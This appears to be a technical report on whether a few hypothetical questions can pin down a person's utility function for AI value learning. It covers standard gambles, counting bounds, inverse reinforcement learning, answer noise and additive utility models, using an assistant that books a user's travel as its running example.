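# Can simple hypothetical questions determine what a person values? The limits of preference elicitation for value learning

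## The question and the terms it needs

Preference elicitation means learning what a person wants by asking them chosen questions. In AI research, it is part of value learning, the attempt to have a machine learn from data what people care about. The philosopher Steve Petersen gives the usual reason for this approach in *Machines learning values* (2020), which is that human values seem too complex to program by hand. The data can be people's answers to questions or their behavior in ordinary life.

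Suppose an assistant can ask its user, Anna, twenty questions about imagined cases, each of which takes her a minute or two to answer. It then books her travel, renews or cancels her insurance, and accepts or declines invitations on her behalf. Could her twenty answers be enough for the assistant to choose as she would want, including in cases the questions didn't cover?

Researchers have built systems close to this one. Tiwari (2026), in *GUIDE*, describes a program that questions a user in conversation and then recommends investments. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, let an assistant ask up to five questions about how a user likes explanations written. The assistant then predicts the user's preferences on points it didn't ask about. Both experiments used simulated users, so they don't show how well the methods work on people.

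### Outcomes, preferences and utility

An *outcome* is a way things could turn out, described as fully as the decision requires. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, represent it as a list of attributes with a value for each. For a flight, the list might be a price of 180 euros, one change, and arrival at nine in the morning. Any such list leaves many details unspecified. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, allows for them by defining an outcome as a set of fully specific possible worlds, so "Anna lands at nine" covers worlds in which she slept on the plane and worlds in which she did not.

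A *preference* is a comparison between outcomes. Anna prefers a direct flight at 240 euros to a flight with one change at 180.

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, so that a person prefers the option with the higher expected number. Say Anna's utility is 1 for the direct flight, 0.6 for the flight with a change, and 0 for a missed connection that delays her by a day. An even chance of the direct flight or the missed connection has expected utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so she would rather have the flight with a change for certain. The scale is arbitrary, because adding a constant to every number, or multiplying them all by the same positive constant, changes none of her choices. Braziunas and Boutilier follow the custom of setting the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. A *standard gamble*, a choice between a sure outcome and a lottery over the best and the worst, is then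 used to find the utility of each outcome in between. If Anna is indifferent between outcome *x* for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise, then *u*(*x*) = *p*.

Utility functions grow quickly as attributes are added. Six attributes with four possible values each make 4,096 different flights, and ten make more than a million. Wang and Boutilier, who work on automated decision aids, start from the premise that a utility function is often too large to elicit in full.

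A *reward function* applies the same idea to behaviour over time. It assigns a number to each step, and the numbers are added up over a course of events. If a month with the bills paid scores 1 and a month with an overdraft scores -5, a year with eleven good months and one overdraft scores 6. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah treats the choice between the two kinds of function as unimportant so long as both can depend on the whole history. De Font-Reaulx thinks the difference matters for psychology. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination, which she values because she wants to avoid the flu, not because she finds being vaccinated rewarding. A learner that attaches reward to the vaccination itself correctly predicts her next visit to the clinic but misses her reason for going, so it cannot infer that she wants to be free of flu.

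### Asking and observing

A *hypothetical query* asks a person to choose between or rate described outcomes that their answer will not bring about. For example, an assistant might ask Anna, "If the airline cancelled your flight home, would you rather take a night train or wait until morning?" Her answer may affect what the assistant does next year, but it won't bring about either of the outcomes described.

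In *elicitation*, a system uses such queries to learn a person's preferences. It picks a question, records the answer, revises its estimate of the preferences, and picks the next question. In *observation*, the system learns from what the person does in situations that arise in ordinary life, as when an assistant reads through three years of Anna's bookings.

The two sources can disagree. Anna says she would pay 30 euros extra to go by train, but her bookings show that she flies whenever flying is cheaper. Her answer is a *stated preference*, and her bookings seem to show a *revealed preference*. Economists have long argued over which should count as evidence. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) raises the question of whether to admit only experiments with actual choices or also those with hypothetical prizes. It also notes that Kenneth Arrow and Paul Samuelson, two founders of modern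 welfare economics, held in their early work that the most anyone could elicit from an individual was a bare ranking of options.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the main technique for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem for behaviour that the learner assumes is optimal. If Anna catches the six o'clock flight every Monday, the algorithm looks for rewards that would make that flight her best choice. A reward for arriving early would fit, and so would a reward for saving money if the flight is also the cheapest.

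Developers already use preference elicitation on a large scale to train language models. They ask people, or other models standing in for people, which of two outputs for the same request is better. The developers then fit a reward function to these comparisons and train the language model to produce outputs that score highly on it. According to a research brief from IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, the purpose of such methods is to assign values to options based on preferences that people have expressed.

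*Regret* is the value lost by acting on a learned function instead of the true one. If the assistant books a flight worth 0.6 to Anna when one worth 0.9 was available, the regret is 0.3. A badly wrong function can still cause no regret. If the assistant had estimated the same two flights at 0.2 and 0.7, respectively, it would have booked the better one. Braziunas and Boutilier conclude that complete knowledge of a person's preferences is hard to obtain and usually unnecessary for an optimal decision. They treat questioning and deciding as one process, in which another question is worth asking only if the improvement it may bring to the decision outweighs the effort of answering.

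### What makes a query simple

A simple query briefly describes a few outcomes and gets an answer within minutes. The queries in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) are roughly at the upper limit of what counts as simple. Participants compared two ways a national system for allocating donor hearts might perform. Each option was a column of six figures, including years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, and the distance a heart travels. They could choose one option or mark the pair as too close to call. The 26 people who finished needed about 40 comparisons on average, with a range of 17 to 74. Those who gave up did so after about eight, and the researchers excluded them.

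According to Braziunas and Boutilier, people can meaningfully compare outcomes with no more than five or six attributes. For larger problems, they propose local queries, which hold most attributes fixed and vary a few. For example, a query might fix the airline, day and price, then ask whether you would rather land at nine after changing planes or at noon without changing.

Simplicity can also describe how a person thinks about a case. In *Simple and composite partial preferences*, Stuart Armstrong calls a preference simple when the person forms a single mental model of the case and makes a single comparison within it, as when they judge that no object of merely sentimental value is worth a human life. The subject need not be familiar. The "one-step hypotheticals" he proposes in *One-step hypothetical preferences* are short questions that may make a person judge a kind of case for the first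 time.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Whether twenty questions are enough depends heavily on what the assistant will do with the answers. Paul Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes a spectrum. At the ambitious end, the system learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing their goals if they died tomorrow or, if humanity disappeared, to rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. At the narrow end, it learns that someone is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a software bug without introducing new ones.

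Shah defines the ambitious goal more precisely as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour, which a more capable system can then maximise to do better for people than they could do for themselves. *What is narrow value learning?* defines narrow value learning as producing the behaviour people want in a limited domain, with no expectation that it will carry over to new circumstances. This definition concerns what the system does, whereas Christiano's concerns which goals it learns, though Shah thinks both describe the same thing. Domains range from very narrow, such as learning what food someone likes, to very broad, such as learning their life goals and helping them achieve those goals.

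In this report, *ambitious* value learning means finding one function that represents a person's values well enough for a far more capable system to optimise, and *narrow* value learning means learning enough about those values for a bounded task.

An assistant that only books flights chooses among options similar to those it asked about, and Anna can complain if it chooses badly. A stronger system faces a wider range of cases. De Font-Reaulx observes that the more outcomes an AI can influence, the more outcomes it must value correctly, including unprecedented catastrophes. Shah adds that even small errors in specifying a goal can lead to bad results.

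Christiano thinks the narrow approach goes further than it first appears, though he grants part of the case that only the ambitious version matters in the long run, since a sufficiently clever machine will make plans far beyond the correction of errors that people easily recognise. People have clear instrumental goals, such as staying in effective control of the AI systems they use and understanding better what they want. A system could use all its ingenuity to serve those goals and keep asking questions as circumstances changed, without settling in advance how Anna feels about population ethics. Ambitious learning would have to settle such questions in advance, and Christiano considers it unsolved even in what he calls the easy goal inference problem, where the learner knows what a person would do in every possible situation.

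### The optimistic argument

The case for thinking that a few simple questions could determine what a person values rests on four premises.

1. The person has a fixed utility function. Anna's trade-off between money and time exists before the assistant asks about it, and the asking does not change it.
2. Her answers report that function with only small errors. She may slip when two flights are nearly equal in value to her, but seldom when they are far apart.
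3. Structure in the function, or prior knowledge about people like her, makes few answers enough. The assistant can work out thousands of comparisons from the handful she made.
4. The learned function holds in situations never asked about. What she said about flights and trains also guides the assistant when a ferry line opens, or when a strike closes every airport in the country.

If all four hold, the assistant has a stable target, evidence about it, a way to extend that evidence, and a justification for applying the result to new cases.

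Working systems rely on these premises, often explicitly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that inverse reinforcement learning and the training of language models on human feedback both assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. In the heart transplant study, Zilberstein and colleagues assume that each participant has a true set of weights on the six figures. They allow a margin of error, δ, for imperfect answers. When someone chooses *x* over *y*, they conclude only that *u*(*x*) is at least *u*(*y*) − δ. They keep the number of questions down by assuming that utility is a weighted sum, which leaves six weights to find. They ask about hypothetical combinations of figures, whether or not any actual policy could achieve them, so that the resulting function can rank whatever policies become feasible later.

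They also ran a check that bears on premise 4. After the questioning, each participant answered ten more comparisons drawn at random. The learned function agreed with 75.8 per cent of the answers, or 80 per cent excluding the pairs that participants had called too close. These questions were new, but they were hypothetical like the earlier ones.

A weighted sum is one of several candidates for premise 3. Bose and colleagues use regularities across a population. For example, users who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so an answer about one shifts the prediction about the other. De Font-Reaulx appeals to how a person's values cohere, and hopes to support premise 4 in the same way. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values,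 such as health.

How strong each premise must be depends on the task. If the assistant is booking Anna's flights for a year, her taste in flights must not change during that year, and her answers must be accurate enough to pick out a good flight from those on sale. Managing her estate for decades after her death requires that her deepest priorities are settled now and that twenty short answers apply to a world she never saw.

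## What one hypothetical choice reveals and how many choices a utility function takes

Anna's trip home has five possible outcomes: a direct flight, a flight with one change, a flight the next morning, a night train, and a missed connection that delays her by a day. The assistant asks whether she would rather take the night train or the flight with one change, and she picks the flight. If her answers match her utility function without error, this choice implies that *u*(flight with one change) ≥ *u*(night train). It doesn't reveal how large the difference is or anything about the other three outcomes.

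Suppose the assistant already knows that the direct flight is best and the missed connection worst, and sets their utilities at 1 and 0. Three unknown utilities remain, each between 0 and 1, so every candidate function is a point in a cube. Anna's answer makes a flat cut through the cube and removes the half in which the train has the higher utility. Each further choice makes another flat cut, and every point that remains after all the cuts fits her answers equally well.

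How much of the cube a question removes can depend on the answer. Suppose the assistant offers Anna a choice between the flight with a change for certain and a gamble with a 95 per cent chance of the direct flight and a 5 per cent chance of the missed connection. If she takes the gamble, the assistant learns only that the flight with a change is worth at most 0.95, and 95 per cent of the cube remains. If she refuses it, only 5 per cent remains. Because the assistant can't know her answer in advance, the safest question is one that leaves half the cube either way. No yes-or-no question is guaranteed to remove more than half.

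### From an order to numbers

Seven well-chosen comparisons are enough to sort five sure outcomes from best to worst. Further comparisons between sure outcomes teach the assistant nothing more, because any utilities in the right order fit the answers. Anna's utilities might be 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0, or they might be 1, 0.45, 0.4, 0.3 and 0. Both lists predict the same choice between any two sure outcomes, but they can lead to different choices when chance is involved. If she can have either the flight with a change for certain or an even chance of the direct flight or the missed connection, she takes the sure flight under the first list (0.6 against 0.5) and gambles under the second (0.45 against 0.5). An assistant that books connections regularly takes chances like this on her behalf, so it needs to know how far apart the utilities are as well as their order.

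Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring those distances with lotteries, as the standard gamble does. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If you would swap Bangkok for a lottery between the other two only when the chance of Cardiff reaches 3/4, then Bangkok's value to you is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If you would accept the lottery with only a small chance of Cardiff, you value Bangkok barely more than Amsterdam.

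This reading assumes that you value a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived that assumption from conditions on preferences alone. They proved that a person's preferences between lotteries maximise the expected value of some utility function, unique apart from its scale and zero point, exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
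- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a chance of B is at least as good as the same chance of A, whenever both lotteries give the same thing otherwise.

In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, the philosopher Stefánsson adds the condition that only the final probabilities count, which he says people often forget. A prize for three heads in a row is worth as much as the same prize for drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight, since each has a 1/8 chance.

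Together the axioms let the assistant predict choices it never asked about. Suppose Anna's utilities are those on the first list, and a cheap ticket gives her an even chance of the flight with a change (0.6) or the night train (0.3). By continuity, the flight with a change is as good to her as a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of the direct flight and a 40 per cent chance of the missed connection. The night train is as good as the same kind of lottery with a 30 per cent chance of the direct flight. Independence allows the assistant to replace the two outcomes with those lotteries. Stefánsson's condition then reduces the result to a single lottery with a 45 per cent chance of the direct flight. The next-morning flight is only as good as a 40 per cent chance, so Anna should prefer the ticket. With just the three measured utilities, the assistant can do the same calculation for any of the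 infinitely many lotteries over the five outcomes.

The usual defence of the transitivity axiom is that someone who violates it will pay for a series of trades that leaves them with what they started with, minus the money. Continuity looks wrong to people who say that no chance of winning £10 could justify any risk of death, though Stefánsson points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a £10 note. People violate independence in some well-known experiments, which affects how far their answers can be trusted.

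Completeness is the problematic axiom for an assistant that works by asking hypothetical questions. Stefánsson quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who wrote in 1962 that it was perhaps the most questionable axiom. Aumann argued that some choices might be so hypothetical that a person would never face them, and might feel unable to reach an "honest" decision about them. A question with only two boxes hides this difficulty, because Anna has to tick one whether or not she has a preference.

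### The standard gamble as a binary search

Health economists use the standard gamble to put numbers on states of health. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* describes the conventional version, in which the sure outcome is life in some state of health for a given period and the gamble brings either perfect health or immediate death.

People may find it hard to name the probability at which they are indifferent, so interviewers often narrow it down with a series of choices. A binary search, which tests the middle of the remaining interval with each question, needs the fewest questions. Suppose Anna's utility for the flight with a change is 0.6, but the assistant hasn't been given this number.

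| Chance of the direct flight in the gamble | Anna's choice | Her utility lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | the sure flight | 1/2 and 1 |
| 3/4 | the gamble | 1/2 and 3/4 |
| 5/8 | the gamble | 1/2 and 5/8 |
| 9/16 | the sure flight | 9/16 and 5/8 |

Four choices leave an interval 1/16 wide. If the assistant takes the midpoint as its estimate, the error is at most 1/32.

Clinical interviews often use a slower search. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, the interviewer might offer a choice between a certain good breast reconstruction and a gamble with a 95 per cent chance of an excellent one and a 5 per cent chance of a poor one. If the patient takes the gamble, the interviewer lowers the 95 to 90, and so on until the patient prefers the sure result. The interviewer repeats this for seven intermediate outcomes. Reaching a utility of 0.6 in five-point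 steps takes eight or nine questions, while halving takes five and is at least as precise. *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire* calls this downward search top-down titration, and describes a "ping-pong" method that jumps between high and low probabilities. It cites an earlier study in which a postal version of the downward search was unworkable because many patients had trouble understanding the task.

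The assistant can now count the questions it needs for all five of Anna's outcomes if it starts with no idea of her preferences. It first finds the best and the worst. Comparing two pairs, then the two winners, then the two losers takes four comparisons. It then compares the fifth outcome with the current best and, if the fifth loses, with the current worst, so six comparisons are always enough. Each of the other three outcomes takes four gambles, which adds twelve questions. The total is at most 18, within the twenty Anna agreed to.

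This result supports the optimistic view. With fewer than twenty short answers, the assistant can estimate the utility of every outcome to within 1/16 and predict Anna's choice between any two lotteries over those outcomes, unless the lotteries have nearly equal expected utilities. But the result depends entirely on there being only five outcomes.

### Twenty attributes

Suppose instead that a trip is described by twenty yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is direct, leaves before eight or includes a checked bag. These attributes can combine in 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways, and each combination is an outcome. If Anna's utility function can be anything, the assistant can't infer the value of one outcome from the value of another. Anna would have to answer four gambles for each outcome except the best and the worst, or 4,194,296 in all. Finding the best and the worst would take up to 1,572,862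 more comparisons. At a minute per answer, the gambles alone would take Anna about eight years without a break.

A better questioning method would not help much, because the number of answers limits how many utility functions the assistant can tell apart. If it asks *K* yes-or-no questions, there are only 2^*K* possible sequences of answers, even if it chooses each question based on the earlier answers. If more than 2^*K* utility functions are possible at the start, at least two of them produce the same sequence, and if one of those is Anna's, the assistant can't tell which. Identifying one of *M* candidates therefore takes at least log₂ *M* answers in the worst case.

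An arbitrary function that gives each of *d* outcomes one of *N* levels has *N*^*d* possible forms, so identifying it can take at least *d* log₂ *N* binary answers. With 1,048,576 outcomes and sixteen levels, the bound is 4,194,304. The gambles take eight fewer only because the assistant doesn't need to measure the best and worst outcomes once it has found them.

With five outcomes, any of the five can be the best, any of the other four can be the worst, and each of the remaining three can fall in any of sixteen intervals. That makes 5 × 4 × 16³ = 81,920 candidates. Separating them takes at least 17 answers, and the procedure above takes 18, so a better procedure could save at most one answer.

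Anna's twenty answers can distinguish at most 1,048,576 candidate utility functions, just enough to cover every way of assigning one of sixteen levels to each of five outcomes.

Twenty answers could identify Anna's favourite of the 1,048,576 trips if she says for each attribute whether her ideal trip would have it. The bound allows this because there are only 2^20 possible favourites. But if no airline sells that trip, the assistant still doesn't know how she ranks the others. She may want a direct flight and an afternoon departure, and her answers don't show which she would rather give up.

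The argument doesn't depend on the person's psychology or the learner's intelligence. A far more capable system faces the same bound, because it also can't distinguish between two utility functions that produce the same answers. There are two ways to reduce the number of questions needed.

One way to ask fewer questions is to get more information from each answer. A question with *m* possible answers can replace log₂ *m* yes-or-no questions, so a respondent who can name the indifference probability to the nearest sixteenth answers one question instead of four. A million outcomes would still require about a million questions.

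The other option is to start with fewer candidate utility functions. If each attribute adds a fixed amount to utility regardless of the others, about twenty numbers describe the whole function. The assistant can justifiably assume this only if Anna's preferences have that structure, which we can't learn from the counting argument.

### A logarithmic number of experiments

One result in inverse reinforcement learning appears to beat the bound. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider a learner that designs the situations in which an agent acts and watches what it does, instead of asking it questions. Their examples include a psychologist who rearranges a maze to find out what a mouse wants. The agent can be in any of *d* states, each with a reward. In each experiment, the learner picks an environment, meaning the rules for how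 actions lead from one state to another, and sees what the agent does. Amin and Singh show that the learner can find every reward to within ε after O(log(*d*/ε)) experiments, a number that grows only in proportion to the logarithm of *d*/ε.

Here "find" means to determine up to scale and zero point. They also exclude an agent that values every state equally, because any behaviour is optimal for it. The remaining uncertainty comes from a lack of variety in what the learner has seen. In one of their mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. Only *x* may be rewarding, or a square *y* on the way may be rewarding too. The learner can find out by moving the walls. If the agent turns aside to *y* when *x* is at least eleven steps away and *y* at most four, *y* must be worth something, and the distances show roughly how much, as probabilities do in a standard gamble.

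Their algorithm has two stages, and both are close to what the assistant did with Anna's five outcomes.

1. The learner looks for the state with the highest reward by a knockout tournament. It groups the states in pairs and gives the agent two actions in each state, one to stay and one to move to the other state of the pair. An agent that stays shows that its present state is at least as good as the other. All the pairs fit into one experiment, so each experiment halves the number of candidates, and log₂ *d* experiments find the best state. A second tournament finds the worst.
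2. The learner makes the best and worst states permanent, so that an agent who enters one never leaves. In every other state, the agent can stay for good or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best otherwise. This is a standard gamble. The learner runs a separate binary search on α for each state, and all the searches advance by one step in each experiment.

For 1,048,576 states and a precision of 1/16, the two tournaments take 20 experiments each and the gambles take 4, so 44 experiments are enough. This is consistent with the counting bound, which applies to the number of answers rather than experiments. Each experiment shows what the agent would do in every state at once, so the 44 experiments contain over six million separate choices, about four million of them gambles. In general, the number of gambles is still about *d* log₂(1/ε), as the bound requires,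 so this method wouldn't save Anna any work if she had to answer the questions one at a time.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) compares a learner that chooses its own tasks with one that doesn't. A learner that can choose any tasks needs only O(log(1/ε)) of them. It adds a known bonus or penalty to each state and sees whether the person stays there or leaves for a reference state. If the tasks come from elsewhere, and the learner must act in each one and gets a demonstration only when it does badly, then in the worst case it makes on the order of *d* log(1/ε) mistakes, whatever algorithm it uses. The proof uses tasks that each concern the reward of a single state, much like putting hypothetical choices to someone one by one instead of in parallel, and this brings back the factor *d*.

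Amin and Singh call it unrealistic to assume that a learner can rearrange an agent's world at will, so they propose a greedy method for a learner with a limited set of environments. At each step, the learner picks the environment that would rule out the most reward functions in the worst case. They tested this method, not the two-stage search, on simulated agents in a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The learner could change the grid only by adding walls.

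After 25 mazes, the greedy method's largest error on any square averaged 0.27 over 20 simulations. The better of two methods that drew mazes at random had an average error of 0.97, about the size of the small rewards. A learner given only one maze had an error above 5, even with the best of 100 mazes and the best setting of its fitting procedure. So varied and well-chosen situations helped a great deal, at least for an agent that always acts optimally, as Amin and Singh assume throughout.

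### What errors do to the count

In a binary search, one wrong answer can permanently exclude the true value. Suppose Anna misreads the first gamble in the table and takes it, though her utility for the flight with a change is 0.6. The assistant concludes that the utility is at most 1/2 and next asks about 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16. She answers all three correctly by choosing the sure flight. The search places her utility between 7/16 and 1/2, and none of her later answers reveals the mistake.

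If each of Anna's 18 answers is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all 18 are right only 15 per cent of the time. The simplest remedy is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. Asking each question seven times, for a total of 126 answers, raises the chance that all 18 results are right to 95 per cent. If Anna is right only six times in ten, reaching the same 95 per cent takes about 185 repetitions of each question, or more than 3,300 answers. The number of repetitions needed roughly quadruples each time the gap between her accuracy and 50 per cent halves.

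Some schemes are more efficient than plain repetition, but they are still limited by how much information each answer carries. An error-free yes-or-no answer carries one *bit*. An answer that is right nine times in ten carries about half a bit, and one that is right six times in ten carries about a thirty-fourth. Even the best scheme would therefore need around 30 answers for the five outcomes at 90% accuracy and more than 500 at 60%. Repetition also relies on the errors being independent. If Anna remembers what she said before, or misjudges small risks the same way each time, seven answers give little more information than one.

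Real errors are unlikely to be equally common on every question. A standard model treats the person as *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that she chooses the better option more often than the worse one and errs less as the difference in value grows. The probability that she picks *x* over *y* is 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)))), where β measures how reliable she is. When the difference is a small amount Δ, the probability is about 1/2 + βΔ/4. Her advantage over a coin toss is then proportional to Δ, so the number of repetitions needed is proportional to 1/Δ². Binary search leads to questions with a small Δ, because each step brings the gamble closer to the point where she is indifferent. Doubling the precision would take only one more question per outcome if she made no errors, but with errors of this kind it takes about four times as many questions.

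The frequency of such errors can suggest how far apart two outcomes are in value, even without a lottery. If Anna picks the flight over the train 95 times in a hundred but the train over the morning flight only 52 times, the first gap is probably larger than the second. But to estimate the gaps, the assistant has to trust its model of her errors.

Recent proofs for several kinds of noisy comparison contain the same 1/ε² factor. In *Efficient Ensemble Selection from Binary and Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a learner compares *m* experts whose ranking varies at random from case to case. In the proof's worst case, one expert does slightly better than chance and the rest do exactly as well as chance. To find that expert, the learner must examine each one about 1/ε² times, which takes on the order of *m*/ε² comparisons. If the same bound applied to *d* outcomes instead of *m* experts, the number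 of comparisons would grow as *d*/ε² rather than *d* log(1/ε). At a precision of 1/16, the factor per outcome would rise from 4 to 256, ignoring constants.

Asking Anna to pick the best of several options at once, instead of comparing pairs, has a drawback when the assistant needs her whole ranking and sees only her top picks. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, the number of choices needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(*P*ε²), where *P* is the probability that the least popular option wins. As *P* approaches zero, learning the full ranking becomes impossible. If Anna almost never picks the night bus or the 5 a.m. flight from a list of ten, the assistant learns little about which of the two she dislikes more. That may not matter if the assistant only books her favourites, but it does when the bus and the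 early flight are the only options left.

The size of the difference between two options also determines how much an imprecise estimate matters, because an error in the learned function reverses their order only if it exceeds that difference (*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, 2026). *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) derives a lower bound on the share of pairs that a learned function orders correctly. The bound is the share of pairs whose true difference is at least some margin *k*, minus a penalty proportional to 1/*k*². The penalty also grows when the comparisons are poorly connected. If Anna compares flights only with flights and hotels only with hotels, her answers don't determine how much more comfortable a flight must be to make up for a worse room.

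Errors also weaken the case for choosing questions cleverly. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a lower bound on the order of *K*² log *K* comparisons per problem for ranking *K* options when the pairs are drawn at random. A learner that chooses each pair based on earlier answers, as a sorting algorithm does, needs only about *K* log *K*. For a hundred options, that is a hundredfold saving. But a sorting algorithm skips comparisons whose results it can infer from others, so it needs answers that are reliable and transitive. Because Anna makes errors, the assistant has to ask extra questions to check her earlier answers, which reduces the saving.

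## How assumptions about structure reduce the number of questions

An assistant that treats each of the 1,048,576 possible trips as a separate unknown needs over four million answers from Anna. But her preferences almost certainly follow patterns. If she prefers a direct flight when she has a checked bag, she probably also prefers one when she has no bag. If the other attributes don't affect this preference either, one answer settles more than half a million pairs of trips.

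### Additive utility

The most economical assumption is that each attribute adds a fixed amount to the utility of a trip, whatever the other attributes are. A utility function of this kind is *additive*. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) gives the classic treatment. For Anna's twenty yes-or-no attributes, the function is

*u*(trip) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₂₀*x*₂₀

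where *x*ᵢ is 1 if the trip has the level of attribute *i* that she prefers and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *w*ᵢ is what the preferred level is worth to her. The worst trip scores 0 and the best scores 1, so the weights add up to 1.

The assumption that Anna's utility is additive may be false. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, explain a condition that Peter Fishburn worked out in the 1960s. Applied to the additive case, it implies that a person's utility is additive exactly when she is indifferent between any two gambles in which each attribute, taken by itself, has the same chances.

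Suppose Anna can choose between two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives her a direct flight with a checked bag, and tails gives her a flight with a change and no bag. In the second, heads gives her a direct flight without a bag, and tails gives her a flight with a change and a bag. Both give her an even chance of flying direct and an even chance of having a bag, so if her utility is additive, she doesn't care which toss she gets. But if she worries that the airline will lose her bag at the change, a bag might add 0.10 to her utility on a direct flight and only 0.02 otherwise. She would then prefer the first toss, which pairs the bag with the direct flight.

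If her utility is additive, the assistant needs only one question per attribute, twenty in all, to find out which level she prefers, because the rest of the trip can't change the answer. The assistant then measures each weight with standard gambles. For the direct flight, she chooses between a sure trip that is direct but has the worse level of everything else and a gamble between the best trip and the worst. The weight is the probability of the best trip at which she is indifferent between the sure trip and the gamble.

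Four gambles were enough for each of Anna's five outcomes, but they leave an error of up to 1/32. Twenty weights that add up to 1 average 1/20, so the error could be more than half the average weight. Ten gambles per weight reduce the maximum error to 1/2048, about 1 per cent of the average weight. Even if all twenty errors go in the same direction, the assistant misjudges a trip by less than 0.01. The total is 20 + 200 = 220 questions, which would take Anna less than four hours instead of eight years. This is consistent with the counting bound, because additivity leaves at most 2^220 candidate functions at this precision.

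### Letting some attributes interact

The assistant could drop the assumption that attributes never interact and let every pair interact. Twenty attributes form 190 pairs, and each pair adds a term for how one attribute changes the value of the other. At ten gambles per term, that adds 1,900 questions and brings the total answering time to about 35 hours. Letting every group of three interact adds another 1,140 terms. Including groups of all sizes brings the total back to more than a million numbers.

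*Generalised additive* models lie between these extremes. They write utility as a sum of smaller functions, each of which depends on a few attributes:

*u*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*[1]) + *f*₂(*x*[2]) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*[*k*])

where *x*[1] is the part of the trip that the first function depends on, and so on. Anna's model might have one function for the direct flight and the bag together, another for the departure time and the hotel night that an early start requires, and a separate function for each of the other sixteen attributes. This adds two interaction terms to the additive model, or about twenty gambles.

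Fishburn's condition now applies to groups, so the model is correct if Anna is indifferent between any two gambles that give each group of attributes the same chances. A single function of all twenty attributes can represent any preferences, so the model reduces the number of questions only if the groups are small. The assistant must therefore know which attributes interact, but Boutilier and colleagues take the groups as given and use questions only to learn the numbers. Pairs of coin tosses like the one above could expose a wrong grouping, but asking about them would use up some of Anna's patience.

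Researchers who work with reward functions usually make the same assumption in terms of *features*, which are measurable properties of a step or a course of events. A reward function is linear in its features if the reward is a weighted sum of them. For a month of travel, the features might be the number of flights, changes and nights away, and the total reward is the sum of each count times its weight. There may be millions of possible months, but Anna's choice between any two of them restricts the same three weights. The six weights in the heart transplant study work this way.

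A feature can combine attributes, such as "has a change and a checked bag", so a linear function can include interactions. But the function can't assign value to a property that none of its features represents.

### How much of the function a decision needs

Even 220 questions are eleven times as many as Anna agreed to answer. The assistant can ask fewer if it aims to make a good booking rather than to learn her whole utility function. Some answers would improve the booking too little to justify her effort. Others wouldn't affect it at all because they concern outcomes that can't happen in the situation at hand, as Craig Boutilier points out in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002).

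Suppose the assistant is choosing between two Friday flights for Anna. One is direct. The other has a change, but it includes a checked bag and leaves after eight. The flights are alike on the other seventeen attributes, so the assistant can ignore those weights. It knows that the bag and the later start are together worth 0.12 to Anna, and it thinks a direct flight is equally likely to be worth 0.10 or 0.20. Without asking, it books the direct flight, which is worth 0.15 on average. If it first asks Anna a question and learns which value is right, it books the direct flight when the value is 0.20 and the other flight when the value is 0.10. The booked flight is then worth 0.20 half the time and 0.12 the other half, or 0.16 on average.

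The difference of 0.01 is the question's *value of information*. If a minute of Anna's time is worth less than that to her, the assistant should ask. If the bag and the later start were together worth only 0.08, the direct flight would be the better choice whatever Anna answered, so the question would be worth nothing, however uncertain the assistant was.

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, built a method on this idea for pregnant women deciding about prenatal tests. A woman could have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities, or neither, and then decided whether to continue the pregnancy. Both tests carried a risk of miscarriage, and the one available earlier was more accurate but riskier. Each of the model's 108 outcomes combined the test, the condition of the fetus, whether the pregnancy was lost, what the woman knew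 and whether she later had another successful pregnancy.

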